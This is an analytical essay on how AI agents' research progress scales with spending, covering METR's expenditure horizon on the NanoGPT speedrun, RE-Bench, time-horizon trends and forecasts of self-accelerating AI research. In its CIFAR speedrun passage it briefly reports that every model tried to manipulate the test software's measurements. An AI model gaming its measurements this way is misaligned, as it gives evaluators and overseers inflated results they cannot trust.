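OpenAI spent far more on determining whether solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up", or reach infinite values in a finite time. This was one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a \$1 million prize, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's \$1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had found a proof that solutions can blow up. The agents ran on an unreleased model and took 88 hours.

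According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, the agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the Navier–Stokes problem and about 300 billion across all the problems OpenAI gave them. Willison calculated that 300 billion output tokens would cost \$15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, which would make the Navier–Stokes share about \$6.5 million. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives also put the cost in the "millions of dollars". These figures don't include the cost of developing the model.

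OpenAI would have lost more than \$5 million if the prize were the only benefit, but the proof is also valuable to mathematics, and the publicity is valuable to OpenAI. A cost that would be absurd for one of o3's \$3,000 puzzles could be reasonable here, because almost anyone could have solved those puzzles for a few dollars, while no one could have hired a person to settle Navier–Stokes at a known price.

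The result would also appear at very different points depending on whether the axis measures total agent time or elapsed time. The proof took less than four days, but if all 10,000 agents worked the whole time, they did 880,000 hours of work, which would have taken a single agent about a century. Noam Brown argued in June that the time needed for large amounts of computation would slow AI progress. Running agents in parallel reduces elapsed time when they can divide up the work, but it doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

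The Navier–Stokes result is weaker evidence about returns to spending than the unit-distance problem, because a single success gives only one point on the curve. It doesn't show whether 1,000 agents would have found the proof, or how often 10,000 would succeed if OpenAI ran them again. OpenAI also started the project after hearing rumours that two of the prize problems had been solved, and credit for the result is disputed. The same spending might achieve much less on an open problem where nobody has reason to think a solution is close.

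## Comparing agents with people

There is no human cost figure to compare with OpenAI's spending on Navier–Stokes. For smaller tasks, researchers can get one by giving experts the same task and plotting their scores against budget too. In most comparisons so far, agents have done better than people on small budgets and worse on large ones. The budget at which the two curves cross is a simple measure of how much human work an agent can replace, but it depends heavily on how researchers price human effort and on who has already worked on the task.

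### The eight-hour crossing in RE-Bench

The best-known comparison is *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a set of seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks first released in 2024. The team collected 71 eight-hour attempts from 61 experts. The experts scored above zero in 82 per cent of attempts and matched or beat the team's own strong solution in 24 per cent.

With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the best agent.

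These hours are totals across several attempts, of which only the best counts. An agent with a budget of eight hours could make one attempt of eight hours, four of two hours or sixteen of half an hour. Each expert attempt lasted eight hours, so the experts' 32-hour result is the best of four attempts.

The 32-hour result is harder to interpret because it uses the best of four attempts, and with 61 experts making 71 attempts, those four would usually come from different people. The best score reflects the most skilled or luckiest expert and doesn't show what one expert would achieve in four working days. The experts' twofold lead at 32 hours may therefore come mainly from their scores varying more at the top than the agents' did.

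The fourfold lead at two hours also needs some caution. People may spend much of that time reading the code and setting up, which would keep their scores low and inflate the ratio. The point near eight hours where the scores cross is more reliable because it depends only on which group scored higher.

The agents in the original study ran on models that are now far behind, but later results rarely show how the point at which people overtake agents has moved. METR points out that most benchmarks of AI research either have no human baseline or give one at a single length, such as eight or 40 hours. The technical reports for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 use thresholds of this kind, where a model passes if it reaches a score that people take a certain time to reach on average. Passing an eight-hour threshold shows that a model has caught up with people at eight hours, but not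 how far ahead it is or whether people would overtake it if both had 40 hours.

### An agent with limited reach

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) offer an explanation for why agents start faster than people but finish behind them. They compare an agent to a short robot in an orchard, which picks low apples faster than a person can but never reaches the high ones. The apples stand for possible improvements to a program, and an apple's height stands for how hard that improvement is for the agent to find.

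The share of improvements that nobody has found yet is

R = λ e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of improvements the agent can find, x_H and x_A are the amounts spent on people and agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which that spending yields new improvements. Both people and agents can find the improvements in the first term, but only people can find those in the second. The exponentials mean that each extra dollar yields a constant fraction of the remaining improvements.

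Suppose agents can reach 40 per cent of the improvements and find them at ten times the human rate, so that λ = 0.4, r_H = 1 and r_A = 10. One unit of spending is then enough for people working alone to find 63 per cent of all improvements. The table shows the percentage still undiscovered after different amounts of spending.

| Total spending | People only | Agents only | Agents first, then people |
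|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 90% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.18 | 84% | 67% | 67% |
| 0.51 | 60% | 60% | 48% |
| 1.00 | 37% | 60% | 29% |
| 2.00 | 14% | 60% | 11% |

Agents start far ahead of people but level off at 60 per cent, because they cannot make any of the remaining improvements. People catch up at a spending of about 0.51. AtCoder contestants likewise kept improving for days after the agents had levelled off.

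Cunningham and Shetty also give examples from AI research. In March 2026 the researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to a training program over two days. About 20 helped, and together they took about 11 per cent off the training time needed to match an older model. Karpathy called the changes real but not groundbreaking. In the NanoGPT speedrun, two of the patches from AI systems cut training time by about 1.2 and 0.9 per cent, while Muon, a training method invented by people, cut it by 21 per cent. Muon was invented early in the contest, when larger gains were available, so this comparison exaggerates the difference between agents and people.

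### When to switch to people

The last column of the table follows the cheapest plan, which is to spend on agents until a dollar finds as much when spent on people, and then switch. One more unit of spending on agents finds improvements at the rate r_A times the share still within their reach. One more unit on people finds them at the rate r_H times everything that remains. The two rates are equal when spending on agents reaches

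x_A = (1 / r_A) × ln[λ(r_A − r_H) / ((1 − λ) r_H)]

With the numbers above, this is

(1 / 10) × ln(0.4 × 9 / 0.6) = ln 6 / 10 ≈ 0.18

By then the agents have found five-sixths of the improvements they can reach, or a third of the total. People would have spent about 0.41 to find as many, so the agents save 0.23. METR calls this the cost saving and says it reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the crossing point does. After the switch, people find the same fraction of the remaining improvements per dollar as they would have without agents, so the saving stays at 0.23.

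A firm that kept paying for agents until the curves crossed would waste a lot of money. Between 0.18 and 0.51, agents find another 6 per cent of all improvements, while people would find 19 per cent for the same money.

An efficient firm may therefore spend little on agents even when they are valuable. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) shows this with the exponent of the curve that relates value to spending. At the best budget, the last dollar spent adds one dollar of value. Raising a budget of E by 1 per cent then adds 0.01E to the value V, a gain of E/V per cent, so the exponent at that point is E/V. When the exponent is small, the firm spends little relative to the value it gets.

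If agents have an exponent of 0.1 at their best budget, \$1,000 spent on them produces \$10,000 of value. If people have an exponent of 0.5 at theirs, producing the same value takes \$5,000. Agents would then account for half of the total value but a sixth of the spending. This assumes that the value of the agents' work can be added to the value of the people's work, which isn't true when both look for the same improvements.

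### Why two agents don't equal two people

At the crossing point, agents and people have made equal progress for equal money, but doubling the spending on people then gives much more further progress than doubling the spending on agents. In the example, spending another 0.51 units on people reduces the undiscovered share from 60 to 36 per cent, while spending the same amount on agents reduces it from 60.2 to 60.0 per cent. Another copy of the agent searches for the same easy discoveries, and few of those are left.

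The crossing point also depends on who has worked on the program before. Earlier human work shrinks both terms of the formula by the same factor, so agents and people both find fewer improvements than they would in an untouched program, and the curves still cross at 0.51. Earlier agent work shrinks only the first term. If other agents have already spent 0.18 on the program, an identical agent falls behind people from its first dollar.

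A similar effect may have appeared in the CIFAR speedrun, where contestants train a small image classifier as fast as possible. The post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not improve the current record, which came from the company Hiverge. Hiverge's AI system has also contributed to NanoGPT. When the two models started from the previous record, by the researcher Keller Jordan, they found gains, mostly through minor tuning. The newer model Fable 5 improved on the Hiverge program by 22 per cent, but the real gain may be smaller because every model tried to manipulate the test software's measurements, which produced that figure.

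Cunningham and Shetty give loose estimates of how much professional work agents can do. In one place they put it at about a week as of March 2026, and in another at about a month.

Their model also rests on the strong assumption that people are as likely to find a hard improvement as an easy one. In practice, people probably find many of the easy ones first. A program that experts have worked on for years would then have few easy improvements left for an agent, and the crossing point would come earlier than the formula implies. Cunningham and Shetty add that the model leaves out how real searches can be directed towards promising areas and how scarce computing power can limit experiments.

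### What people spend for 1 per cent

In July 2026 METR used the crossing point to define a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person given equal money make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the person only on budgets below the horizon. METR tested the idea on the NanoGPT speedrun, where contestants had set 82 records and cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes by April 2026.

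To draw the human curve, METR interviewed two contributors who had set 25 of the records between them. They recalled spending 142 hours on six records that together improved the time by 9.8 per cent, or about 14 hours for each 1 per cent. Most of those hours went into ideas that failed.

METR also asked Claude Opus 4.6 to estimate the effort behind every record from the code and the discussion around it. Its estimates came to about 10 hours per 1 per cent. For the six records in the interviews, its total was 37 per cent too low, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58, giving about 16 hours. At \$150 an hour, that comes to \$2,400, which METR rounded to \$2,500.

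The human curve is then a straight line, with each further \$2,500 buying another 1 per cent improvement. METR found that this price stayed about the same while the record fell from three minutes to one and a half, although one might expect improvements to get more expensive as the easy ones run out. METR doubts the price would stay constant over a wider range.

### Six runs of up to \$10,000

METR gave six models one long run each, with up to \$10,000 for tokens and experiments over five days. The models started from record 78, which was set in March 2026 and had a training time of 85.56 seconds. When a version appeared to make progress, METR ran it at least 40 more times, which removed the noise that inflates a best-so-far curve.

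GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gained nothing, so their expenditure horizons were zero. The other four had horizons between \$600 and \$3,300. GPT-5.5 made the training program about 1 per cent faster and had a horizon of \$2,300, while Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5 per cent faster and had a horizon of \$3,300. At METR's price, people with the full \$10,000 would have gained 4 per cent.

Each model had only one run, so chance could explain the difference between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. The gap between these two and the models that gained nothing is more convincing, because it persisted across the repeated measurements and matches the order in which the models were released.

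METR thinks its agents ran their experiments wastefully, but argues that a cheaper setup would barely change the horizons. If an agent quickly gains G per cent and then stops improving, the human line reaches the same gain at

G × \$2,500

and it makes no difference whether the agent spent \$500 or \$1,000 getting there. This argument is weaker for the newer models, whose gains kept rising roughly in line with the logarithm of spending into the thousands of dollars. Cheaper experiments would have let them get further along that curve for the same money.

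The continued rise in reward also fits poorly with a fixed limit on what agents can achieve. Perhaps there is no sharp boundary between the improvements an agent can find and those it can't, and some that it can find take it much longer.

METR asked the contest's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, to review the two best agents' work. The maintainer would accept about 70 per cent of the ideas. These accounted for roughly 60 per cent of the speedup from Opus 4.8 and 50 per cent from GPT-5.5. Counting only the speedup from those ideas would lower the horizons to roughly \$2,250 and \$1,250.

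The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its training data, which saved 0.4 per cent. The agent had found the problem by timing individual training steps. Most of the other changes adjusted settings, and GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, mostly combinations of the same few. The maintainer said such changes would be less useful for training other models. Human contributors more often change the model's design or how the system runs.

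The choice of starting point involved a trade-off. In earlier runs, METR started the agents from a five-minute record set in November 2024, but Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements it remembered from later records, so METR discarded those runs. None of the models knew of any records after number 78, but the program at that point already included some changes made by AI systems, which probably shortened the horizons.

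### How much the human price matters

METR's estimate of \$2,500 for a 1 per cent gain is very uncertain, so METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher price. The percentage gain at each crossing is the horizon divided by the price of a 1 per cent gain.

| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8 horizon | Gain at that point | GPT-5.5 horizon | Gain at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \$1,000 | \$120 | 0.12% | \$160 | 0.16% |
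| \$2,500 | \$3,300 | 1.32% | \$2,300 | 0.92% |
| \$10,000 | \$14,400 | 1.44% | \$9,400 | 0.94% |

METR expected the gain at the crossing to be fairly stable when the human price changes. That is true between \$2,500 and \$10,000, where both agents' curves are nearly flat. But between \$1,000 and \$2,500, the gain at the crossing for Opus 4.8 rises elevenfold and its horizon 27-fold. The order of the two models also reverses at \$1,000. The \$14,400 figure exceeds the \$10,000 limit on a run, so it seems to rest on the assumption that Opus 4.8 would have made little further progress.

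The true price is more likely to be above \$2,500 than below it. One contributor spent about 500 hours over a year thinking and talking about ideas in general, which METR's estimate leaves out. That adds about 28 hours to each of the contributor's 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours of direct work reported in the interviews. If other contributors did the same, the price would roughly double to \$5,000, and Opus 4.8's horizon would be around \$7,000. Three of the six records covered in the interviews also drew on published research that somebody else had paid for.

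Leaving out the contributors' computing costs matters much less. The two contributors interviewed each spent \$3,000 to \$4,000 on computing across all their records, or about \$300 per record. The agents used far more computing power, and METR counted all of it.

METR compares the horizons with the roughly \$250,000 worth of work people have put into the contest, and concludes that agents working alone have had little effect on it. But a single agent run is easier to judge against a single human record. METR estimates that the best runs were each worth one or two human contributions. That is a useful result for five days of unsupervised work, even if it cost more than hiring a person.

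### Newer models

The July study used models that companies had already replaced. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* pointed out that Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were missing. METR (2026) has since used a constrained version of the contest, the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, to test models before their release. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, largely because it did well in this contest. That judgment compares two models, so it doesn't show where agents' and people's results cross.

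*NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the computing company Prime Intellect, compares agents with a human record. It covers 153 runs by 18 models on a different track of the contest, which counts training steps instead of seconds and lets contestants change only the training method and its settings. Each model's score is the share of the gap between the starting point and the human record that it closed. The published percentages imply a starting point of about 3,290 steps and a human record of about 2,600, so the share closed after 24 hours can also be calculated.

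| Model | Closed after 24 hours | Closed at the end | Length of best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |

The two newer Claude models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, were clearly ahead of Opus 4.8 after the first day. Fable 5's final lead over Opus 5 is harder to interpret, because its best run lasted three times as long and the two were only five points apart after 24 hours. None of the 18 models reached the human record.

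Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) reports that agents had beaten an earlier human record on the same track. Opus 4.7 reached 2,930 steps, against a human baseline of 2,990. It and GPT-5.5 together carried out about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 GPU hours. Beating the record doesn't establish an expenditure horizon, because that requires knowing what people spent to reach 2,990. An agent that spends enough can hold the record and still be a more expensive way to make progress than human research.

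### When agents lead at every budget

The expenditure horizon exists only if people eventually catch up. METR expects that at some point they won't, and the measure will then have no value to report. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, when agents search much faster than people, the curves cross at about

ln(1 / (1 − λ)) / r_H

With r_H = 1, the curves cross at 0.51 when agents can reach 40 per cent of the improvements, at 2.3 when they can reach 90 per cent and at 4.6 when they can reach 99 per cent. If agents can reach all the improvements and search faster than people, the curves never cross.

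Researchers would have trouble telling a very distant crossing from no crossing at all. People in *RE-Bench* worked for eight hours at a time, so their curve can't show what they would achieve in six months. METR's straight human line can be extended indefinitely, but it depends on each 1 per cent improvement costing the same. If the cost rises as improvements run out, people might never overtake an agent, even where the straight line shows them doing so.

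Once agents outperform people at every budget, METR suggests describing agents the way it describes people, by the dollars they need for each 1 per cent gain or by the exponent of their curve. If agents needed \$500 for a gain that costs people \$2,500, they would be five times as cost-effective on that task. This ratio would hold only near the budget where researchers measured it, because the two curves could still have different shapes.

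A lead for agents at every budget on NanoGPT would also be weak evidence that they lead on tasks that are harder to score. METR chose the contest partly because a training run takes under two minutes, so agents can check an idea quickly and cheaply. Testing a change to how a frontier model is trained can cost millions of dollars, and much research has no single number to improve. METR writes that if agents led in this way across all the work that goes into frontier models, they would have automated AI research by many definitions.

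### People working with agents

All these measures compare agents working alone with people working alone, though most researchers now use agents as assistants. If people chose well when to rely on an agent, their combined curve would be at least as high as either curve alone, but they don't always choose well. METR cites a 2025 study by Becker and colleagues as evidence that people can do worse with AI help than without it.

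METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot experiment in which people attempted the same task with different AI models. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that gives a language model further training. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

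This is a leftward shift of the curve, with human hours on the horizontal axis. It doesn't show how much more or less the Fable 5 group spent on tokens and experiments, so it can't be converted into an expenditure horizon. Both groups had AI help, so the 1.8 measures the advantage of one model over another. The advantage over working without AI could be much larger, or smaller if Opus 4.6 was slowing people down.

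Agents that achieve little alone can still contribute a lot when they work with people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at a whole company, where people and agents work together on many tasks. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

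That is a much larger effect than the July study found on NanoGPT, but both results can be true because Anthropic's staff had newer models and could give agents the work that suited them and do the rest themselves. The company-wide figure is also harder to check than a contest result. METR had to infer how much of the acceleration came from AI, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

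## Projecting future capability from the curves

METR's finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before describes a trend across a series of models. A single run's curve only helps predict what the same model would achieve with a larger budget. To predict how the next model will perform, forecasters need measurements of several models under the same conditions, and each model supplies only one point on that trend.

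Run A on the route planner shows how far apart the two forecasts can be. Its speedup doubles with every tenfold increase in steps and reaches 19.2 at 10,000 steps. If a new model comes out every six months and doubles the score at every number of steps, 10,000 steps will produce a speedup of 76.8 after a year. The original agent would need a million steps to match that, assuming its line stayed straight for another hundredfold increase, and the run would cost \$100,000 instead of \$1,000. Extending run A's line would therefore greatly underestimate next year's agent if new models improve at this rate, but run A provides no evidence about whether they will.

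### Learning speed on EdgeBench

*EdgeBench*, a paper from ByteDance, reports that agents' learning speed doubles about every three months. It defines learning speed as the number of points an agent gains over two hours. The measurement used 18 tasks on which the models' first attempts scored about the same, 6.87 points on average, so that a model with more prior knowledge of a subject wouldn't look like a faster learner. Each model attempted each task three times.

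GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, gained roughly eight times as much in two hours as GPT-5-Codex, released 221 days earlier. Based on these two models alone, learning speed doubled three times, or once every 74 days. The three-month doubling time comes from a line fitted through the two leading models at each release date. At that rate, learning speed would have grown only 5.4-fold in 221 days. Projected over a year, the fitted rate gives 16-fold growth and the faster rate gives 31-fold.

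A larger share of newer models' submissions also set new best scores, so the gains didn't come only from submitting more often. But an agent that writes better code will raise its score more in two hours even if it learns no more from feedback.

The newer agent gains eight times as much in two hours, but how much faster it is depends on how the older agent's gain grows with time. If that gain grew in proportion to time, the older agent would need 16 hours to match what the newer one gains in two. If it followed a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the older agent would need 128 hours.

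The choice of tasks probably makes the trend steeper. When all models start at the same score, a newer model's whole advantage has to appear as a gain. On a task where it starts 20 points ahead, it has less left to gain, so its learning speed might be no higher than the older model's. The trend may therefore not hold on the other 116 tasks.

It also rests on a few leading models over seven months, or about two and a half doublings at the fitted rate. The early gains must have been small, so the ratio is sensitive to noise. For example, if the oldest model gained 3.75 points and the newest 30, the ratio would be 8, but a one-point error in the smaller number could move it as low as 6.3 or as high as 10.9.

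The 100-point scale limits how long the trend can last. An agent that starts at 7 points can gain at most 93. If the fastest model gained 30 points in April, there was room for only 1.6 more doublings, or about five months of growth at the fitted rate. After that, measured learning speed can't keep growing at that rate, even if the models keep improving just as quickly.

### METR's time horizon

A measure based on the length of tasks has no fixed maximum, although researchers have to keep adding longer tasks. The best known is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines by the time a human expert needs for a task. METR runs a model several times on each task in a large set, then fits a curve to its success rates. With the task's length on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

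P = 1 / (1 + (T / h)^b)

P is the chance of success, T is the time the task takes a person, and b sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50 per cent time horizon, h, is the value of T at which P is one half. The 80 per cent horizon is h × 0.25^(1/b). With b = 1, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of four hours has an 80 per cent horizon of one hour.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its chance of success varies from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

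METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives the doubling time for three starting points.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The choice of tasks matters too. With METR's earlier set of tasks, the doubling time from 2024 was 109 days.

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that turned out too low. In January 2026 the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra, who now works at METR, allowed for some acceleration and predicted 24 hours, with a 20 per cent chance of more than 40. Within two months, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The range on that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because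 few of METR's tasks were still hard enough to challenge the model.

In May, METR warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. A 40-hour week would be at the top of Cotra's likely range and twice what the long-run trend implied. The comparison is rough because METR changed the tasks in between.

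The doubling time seems more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, many of which are estimates. People had been timed on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in METR's January set. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's more skilled experts tended to do the harder tasks, a bias that remains untested.

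Equal multiples of the horizon aren't equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Models moved through most of this easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a horizon of an hour. If their underlying ability had kept rising at a constant rate, the horizon should have grown more slowly afterwards. Its growth didn't slow, which is some evidence that ability has been rising faster.

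### How the token limit changes the trend

A time horizon also depends on how many tokens the agent may use. AISI measured 80 per cent horizons on its narrow cyber tasks and found that the leading models reached about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. At the smaller limit, it had earlier estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months. A sevenfold increase is log 7 / log 2, or about 2.8 doublings, so the larger budget is worth

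2.8 × 4.7 ≈ 13 months

of progress at the smaller limit. Anyone who compares this year's horizon at 50 million tokens with last year's at 2.5 million would count the extra spending as a year of better models.

The token limit changes the rate of progress as well as the level. AISI found that the trend for models released over the past year was about 60 per cent steeper at 50 million tokens than at the smaller limit. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months at the smaller limit over that year, it doubled about every 2.9 months at the larger one. A small budget first cuts off the longest tasks, which only the newest models can do. For example, models needed at least 30 million tokens to complete a simulated attack that takes an expert about 20 hours.

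The ratio between the two horizons can't keep growing forever. At these rates, it would grow from 7 to about 20 in a year, which is also the ratio between the token budgets. If an agent needs tokens in proportion to the human time a task takes, 20 times the tokens can extend its horizon by at most a factor of 20, so the two horizons would then have to grow at the same rate.

AISI's figure of 2.9 months is close to *EdgeBench*'s three months and METR's 89 days, but the agreement is weak evidence for a common rate because the three measure different things. *EdgeBench* measures points gained in two hours, METR uses mostly software tasks, and AISI's figure comes from cyber tasks at one particular budget.

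Token budgets are rising too. AISI mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software, work that would have taken an engineer weeks. Between 2.5 and 50 million tokens, the cyber horizon grows roughly as the budget to the power 0.65. If testers allowed ten times as many tokens every year, the extra tokens would multiply the horizon by about 4.5, and better models would multiply it by another 5.9. The published horizon would then grow 26-fold a year, but almost half of that growth, measured on a logarithmic scale, would come from larger budgets and would end when they stopped rising. A forecast for an ordinary user should keep the budget fixed, while a forecast of what a rich laboratory could do should include the larger budgets.

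### Steady growth or a series of jumps

The case for steady growth is that it has described the past well. METR compared straight-line, exponential and hyperbolic growth for models from 2019 to March 2025, and found that the exponential fitted much better and that there was no sign of a slowdown. Without a slowdown in the data, a curve with a ceiling would be a poor choice for a forecast, because small changes in the data could move the ceiling greatly, as they did for the ceilings fitted to *EdgeBench*.

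For growth to stay exponential, computing power and research effort have to increase fast enough to make up for improvements getting harder to find. The growth rate also has to stay the same, and it may already have changed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures, caused by the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Two straight lines with different slopes may therefore describe the past better than one, in which case the steeper line is the better guide until methods change again.

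Progress might instead come in jumps, with each new model quickly making the improvements within its reach and then stalling until the next one arrives. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model would predict this if each release raised the share of improvements that agents can find. Agents would stall only if the remaining improvements were out of reach, not just slower to find. The programming contest and the weaker agents in the NanoGPT speedrun fit this pattern, but agents whose gains kept rising into the thousands of dollars fit it less well.

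A chart of time horizons against release dates has no measurements between one model and the next, so it can't show whether the horizons rise smoothly or in jumps. The two cases would differ in how much the models achieve after their release. If the models stall, running ten times as many copies for six months will achieve little more than the first few weeks did.

### When progress feeds on itself

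Growth could also speed up once agents do the research that produces their successors. A common way to model this uses A for the quality of AI algorithms and R for the amount of research effort:

growth rate of A = k × R^a / A^b

Here k is a constant, a measures how strongly progress responds to effort, and b measures how quickly further improvements get harder to find. If agents do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better algorithms let the same chips run more of them, so R rises in proportion to A. With a suitable constant, the growth rate is then

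k × A^(a − b)

Growth keeps accelerating if a is larger than b, stays exponential if they are equal, and slows if a is smaller. The table assumes the first doubling takes 12 months.

| a − b | Each later doubling | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% shorter than the last | 46 months |
| 0 | the same | 60 months |
| −0.2 | 15% longer than the last | 81 months |

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains how forecasters usually estimate whether full automation would make growth accelerate. When past growth has been steady, research effort raised to a power (R^a) has risen at the same rate as the level of algorithms raised to another power (A^b). If algorithms improved faster than research effort grew, then a must be larger than b, so full automation should make growth accelerate.

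Trammell argues that this leaves out a limit on how many researchers can work at once. Two teams that discover the same thing contribute no more than one. Experiments also have steps that must wait for earlier ones, and more chips can't shorten those steps. The useful amount of research is therefore either the effort available or the effort that current tools can divide up and coordinate, whichever is smaller.

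The outcome then depends on how quickly those tools improve. If they keep up with the growing number of agents, the usual prediction holds. If they fall behind the agents but still improve faster than the technology itself, growth accelerates more slowly. If they improve only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Trammell still thinks an explosion in technology is likely after automation, but says researchers have barely studied this limit. They could test it by giving larger and larger groups of agents the NanoGPT problem for a fixed time and seeing when extra agents stop helping. Ten separate teams of ten agents beat one team of 100, which suggests the limit can matter even for small groups.

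The strongest evidence for this expectation comes from inside the companies. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment of Anthropic found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz adds that, by simple extrapolation, full self-improvement is less than a year away.

If AI help doubles the rate of progress once, capability still grows exponentially, with half the doubling time. Growth is self-reinforcing only if the doubling time keeps shrinking, and Anthropic's data cover too short a period to show that clearly. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, followed by steady growth at a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the points well.

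In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen concludes from the early results of Epoch AI's InnovationEval that agents also can't yet do the whole job. Until they can, people remain part of the loop, and R does not rise in proportion to A.

### Freelance projects and office research

Results from paid work can test these expectations without relying on reward curves. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025), which introduced the benchmark, reported that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3 per cent for Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting.

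The success rate rose 16.5-fold in just over a year, which can't happen again because the rate can't exceed 100 per cent. A fairer measure of the trend is the odds, the ratio of successes to failures. These rose from 0.026 to 0.70, or about 27-fold, doubling roughly every 2.6 months. Another year at that rate would bring the success rate to about 95 per cent.

The result is evidence that agents improve on more than tidy test problems, since freelance projects have no simple automatic check, but it doesn't show whether the growth was steady or came in jumps. Anthropic's table lists both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 21 per cent, so about half of the total came with a single new model. Some of that increase may come from the effort setting, because more effort on each project can raise the score without a better model.

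OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports less favourable results from the company's own research. In October, agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. The odds of success almost tripled in those seven months, doubling about every 4.6 months. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

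If agents succeed on slightly less than half of tasks lasting two to four hours, their 50 per cent horizon on this work is probably between two and three hours. That is far below the working week reported for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is even larger at 80 per cent success. Extrapolating from METR's data gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for September, 133 times the 12-minute estimate from inside OpenAI. When Naam compared the same models on both measures, the ratio was still 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

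Part of the explanation may be that some office tasks are impossible for an agent whatever their length, perhaps because it lacks access to a system or nobody has explained what they want. An agent with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours and b = 1 has an 80 per cent horizon of two and a half hours. If 15 per cent of tasks become impossible, the 50 per cent horizon falls only to seven hours, but the 80 per cent horizon falls to about 38 minutes. If more than 20 per cent are impossible, the agent has no 80 per cent horizon, however capable it is on the rest.

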